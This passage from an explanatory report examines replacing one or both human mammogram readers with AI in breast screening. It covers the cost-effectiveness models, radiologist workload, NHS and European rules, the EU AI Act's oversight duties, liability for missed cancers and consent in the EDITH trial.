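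The differences in health are tiny. One human plus AI adds about 1 hour 40 minutes of healthy life per woman. AI alone adds about 47 minutes, worth £1.80, with a confidence interval from a loss of nearly seven hours to a gain of about eight. Hill and Roadevin give AI alone a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective option, but almost all of its advantage comes from spending less on readers.

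In the analysis, each human reading costs £25.11 and each AI reading costs £5.91 (a £2.02 licence fee plus £3.89 for computing, governance and staff time). Replacing both readers therefore saves about £44 per mammogram. The licence fee comes from a different product, but doubling the AI's costs did not change which option ranked first. *A Systematic Review of the Cost-Effectiveness of Screening Modalities for Breast Cancer* mentions earlier British analyses in which AI could be worthwhile at £4.72 a scan.

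The model's price for the human reading, £25.11, looks much more doubtful. Its average radiologist's salary is £113,962, or about £1.50 a minute over the 1,260 working hours a year used in the Norwegian study of reading time. At that rate, £25.11 would pay for almost 17 minutes. Pensions, overheads and temporary staff push the real cost up, and Hill and Roadevin's figure also allows for arbitration. But if a minute of reading cost £3, twice the salary cost, replacing one reader with AI would lose money, and replacing both would roughly break even.

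Even with the high price, the savings are modest. Hill and Roadevin estimate that AI alone would save £26 million a year, compared with the £199 million spent on the breast programme in 2024/25. On the same basis, replacing one reader would save about £5 million. They warn that these totals come from scaling up a single age group. The EDITH trial will give better figures, because its aims, as listed on ISRCTN, include comparing the cost-effectiveness of its three groups.

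### What the model assumes about errors

The model's figures for AI accuracy are based on data from one Stockholm hospital. Hill and Roadevin took the relative differences between the reading methods there and applied them to English accuracy figures for women of different ages and breast densities. In Stockholm, the AI alone found slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists (246 against 250), but in the simulation it finds 77 more. The reversal might be due to the adjustment for age and density, or to chance. Either way, the small health gain from AI alone is unreliable.

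The model also assumes that the extra cancers found with AI are at the same stages, and as likely to be overdiagnosed, as other cancers found at screening. If more of them are harmless, the model overstates the benefit of AI and fails to count some unnecessary treatment.

Hill and Roadevin's analysis leaves out rare and shared errors. It assumes that each reading method has a stable average accuracy, so it doesn't account for events like the software upgrade in Grampian or the low scores on Philips machines in Switzerland. Hill and Roadevin acknowledge that the AI's performance could change over time, but they discuss only what would happen if it improved.

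By a rough calculation, a fault could make the AI-only programme miss a tenth of the cancers it would otherwise find, or 470 per 100,000 women, without changing the ranking. In the model, replacing one reader leads to 219 more cancers found at screening, 39 fewer deaths and 19 more QALYs per 100,000 women. At the same rates, missing 470 cancers would lead to about 84 more deaths from breast cancer and a loss of about 41 QALYs. At £20,000 per QALY, that is a loss of £8 per woman, against a saving of £160.

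Half a QALY per avoided death seems low, though this is partly because the model gives future health less weight than present health. Even if the true loss were ten times as large, or £82 per woman, AI alone would still rank first. Its ranking is therefore not evidence that a programme could safely do without human readers.

### Why halving the readings frees so little time

Hovda and colleagues also collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres. In 2024, 95 radiologists, the equivalent of 70.7 full-time posts, read 247,122 examinations twice. The researchers allowed one minute per reading, more than twice the measured median, to avoid underestimating the work.

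| Screening task | Full-time radiologists needed | Share of all their work |
|---|---|---|
| First and second readings | 6.5 | 9% |
| Consensus meetings | 2.9 | 4% |
| Examining recalled women | 6.2 | 9% |

Replacing one reader with AI would save about 3.3 full-time posts, or 4.5% of the radiologists' work. The share is small because radiologists spend most of their time on other patients, such as women who have found a lump. Even the busiest centres would each save only about a third of a post, and the smallest, which has one radiologist, would save less than a tenth.

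A small rise in recalls could cancel the saving, because examining a recalled woman takes about an hour, the same time as 60 readings. Hovda and colleagues calculate that raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would require 4.6 more posts. On their figures, the saving disappears at a recall rate of about 4.9%. A rise of 0.7 percentage points, as in the Spanish AITIC trial, would use up about 40% of the time saved. Local testing and quality control of the AI would take more time, some of it from the same radiologists. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI may be finding more cancers.

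The same arithmetic for England gives a saving of about 28 full-time readers, many of whom would be radiographers. *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, the British government's announcement of EDITH, suggested that success could free up "hundreds of radiologists and other specialists". Hundreds of people might each get some time back, but the total would not amount to hundreds of extra radiologists. O'Hare, in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, puts the UK's shortage at almost 2,000 radiologists, or 29% of the number it needs. Hill and Roadevin add that about a quarter of breast radiologists are expected to retire within five years and that the overall shortfall could reach 39% by 2029. The Royal College of Radiologists had this immediate need in mind when it warned against treating EDITH as a quick fix.

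Faster reading may not shorten a patient's wait. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* describes a trial at five NHS hospitals in which AI marked suspicious chest X-rays for earlier reading. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days in one group and 46 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier reading made little difference because the delays came later, in arranging scans and clinic appointments. The trial involved patients with symptoms rather than women having screening mammograms, but a woman recalled after screening also needs an appointment, often with the same radiologists who read mammograms. The time saved on reading would therefore help most if those radiologists spent it on assessment clinics.

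Fewer readings also make it harder for all readers to stay in practice. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that each reader read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. Norway's 95 readers average about 5,200. If AI took half the readings, the average would fall to about 2,600, and there would be enough left for only about 70 people to reach the minimum.

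### Where programmes still need two people

Two human readers remain the standard in NHS breast screening, and a local service cannot decide on its own to drop one. According to *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, using AI counts as a change to the screening test, which the UK National Screening Committee must review. The committee stated in its *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (2021) that no published evidence showed AI to be as good as two independent human readers.

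Much more evidence exists now, but the rule has not changed. Citing Cambridge University's announcement of the EDITH trial, Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that the NHS will change its reading process only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method. For now, a woman in England can get a normal result after a single human reading only as part of research such as EDITH.

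In Germany's screening programme, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The PRAIM study therefore kept both readers even for images that the AI had tagged normal. In AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*, which appears to be a sponsored article, the German researcher Katalinic argues that PRAIM and MASAI justify giving up human double reading when AI is in use. MASAI did test giving up double reading for most women, but PRAIM only simulated leaving images unread.

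Other European guidance is advisory. The European Commission's guidelines suggest adding AI support to double reading, but suggest against replacing two readers with one supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of "very low certainty". The guidelines rate the evidence for using two human readers instead of one as moderate certainty.

The recommendations on AI are also old for a fast-moving field. The European Commission's *Working groups* shows that the panel decided on them in July 2023, before ScreenTrustCAD, PRAIM and MASAI's main results were published. The recommendations had not changed by July 2026.

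According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*, a new Italian guideline from ten scientific societies suggests using AI to decide which mammograms need two readers and which need one. It also suggests adding AI after two people have read a mammogram, but advises against replacing the second reader with AI. Silvia Deandrea, president of the Italian mammography screening group, says the time saved could help regions extend screening to women aged 45–49 and 70–74, which many have not managed to do.

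Triage and outright replacement of the second reader both leave most women with one human reader, but there are reasons to accept only triage. It keeps two people for the mammograms with the highest scores, and a large randomised trial supports it. No such trial of outright replacement will have results until EDITH reports. The European Society of Breast Imaging is less strict. Schiaffino and colleagues think AI could "at least partly" replace one of two readers, provided that programmes closely monitor recalls, biopsies and cancer detection.

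### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will add legal duties to this advice. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an outside body. This covers most diagnostic imaging software, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document how their systems work, keep logs, monitor the systems after sale and make human oversight possible.

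These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are ready first. Manufacturers' associations had asked, unsuccessfully, for medical devices to be covered by device law alone, but Taylor Wessing points out that a separate proposal from December 2025 would still limit how far the Act applies to these devices. The duties that begin in 2028 may therefore be narrower than those in the current text.

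The Act also leaves unclear how much human reading "oversight" involves. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias, but it does not require a person to look at every image. Hovda and colleagues interpret this duty and European guidelines as allowing programmes to replace only one of the two readers at present. They add that a future definition of oversight might allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

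If oversight were defined as monitoring, no person would read the images of low-risk women. But requiring a person to look at every image would not guarantee an independent check either. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, experienced readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they could see its output.

Approval also depends on each product's intended use. Transpara's approvals do not cover leaving mammograms unread by a human, but the FDA has authorised several retinal systems to give a result without a human reading the images, within the limits described earlier.

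### Who answers for a missed cancer

Under English law, a reader who misses a cancer is usually considered negligent only if their work fell below a standard that a responsible body of colleagues would accept. Many misses would not be negligent by that test, because the signs were faint or absent, as in most of the Norwegian interval cancers described earlier.

With AI as the second reader, the remaining radiologist can still be judged in this way. Schiaffino and colleagues hold that the radiologist is responsible for the final interpretation unless the AI is used as a standalone tool. This rule is easy to apply when the AI's marks appear on the radiologist's screen. It is harder to apply when the AI reads independently, because the radiologist never sees the AI's reading if both find nothing suspicious. The radiologist can answer for their own reading, but someone else chose the AI, set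 its threshold and decided that it could replace a colleague. In *Expert comments*, collected in 2021 by NICE, which advises the NHS on new technology, two experts foresaw legal difficulties if AI replaced human readers and cancers were missed.

If no person has read the image, there is no human reader whose work can be judged. The company behind IDx-DR has accepted liability for its system's errors when clinics use it as directed. Such a promise is easier to make for a product with a fixed threshold, a specified camera and a narrow group of patients. It may not cover a patient who never got an appointment after an unusable photograph, or one who skipped a full eye examination because the result was negative.

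Responsibility would be harder to assign in breast screening. In Grampian, an upgrade to the mammography machines changed the scores of another company's AI, and in Switzerland an AI did badly on Philips machines that its licence covered. After a fault like that, a woman might have a complaint against the AI's maker for selling a product that worked badly on an approved machine, or against the hospital for not testing it locally. A hospital that hadn't recorded the AI's scores for each machine would struggle to show what went wrong.

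The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for an injured person to claim against the maker of defective software. It treats software as a product, so the person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But one missed cancer doesn't prove a defect, because every reader and every AI misses some. The person would probably need evidence that the system performed worse than it should have on a particular kind of image, and a screening programme needs years to collect that evidence.

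Overruling the AI creates a different risk for radiologists. Schiaffino and colleagues say that radiologists may always do so and need not explain why in the report. But if the woman later develops cancer, the AI's mark is a record that her images were flagged. If fear of blame made arbitrators recall more of the women they now dismiss, they would find some cancers earlier, but many more healthy women would have unnecessary tests. Each recall takes an hour, so the extra recalls would also soon use up the time saved on reading. A short note of the reason for each dismissal, such as "unchanged since the last mammogram", would take seconds and help both the radiologist's defence and any later audit.

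### What women are told and can refuse

Women who attend a centre taking part in the EDITH trial are included unless they refuse. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* explains that their invitation letters link to details of the trial, and that they can refuse by phone, by email or at the appointment. If a woman refuses in time, two people read her images. If she refuses later, the AI may already have read them, and the trial can only remove her data. Women who take part do not find out which of the three groups they were in.

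Each centre also has a short trial run when it joins, in which two people read the mammograms as usual and may consider the AI's result. This lets staff check that the system works and get used to it before it replaces a reader.

The researchers will ask women how they feel about AI in screening and invite those who refuse it to explain why. The number who refuse will also be informative, because these women are deciding about their own mammograms. It may understate unease, since some women will not follow the link in the letter. A person looks at every image in EDITH, so a low refusal rate would not mean that women accept AI reading mammograms without a person.

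Women's acceptance of AI can affect how many cancers screening finds, as well as the politics of the change. Hill and Roadevin assume that the same number of women would attend whether humans or AI read their mammograms. In their model, one human plus AI finds 4.7% more cancers at screening than two humans. That gain would disappear if one in 22 of the women who now attend stayed away because of the AI, assuming that their risk of cancer was average. The gain from AI alone would disappear if one in 61 stayed away.
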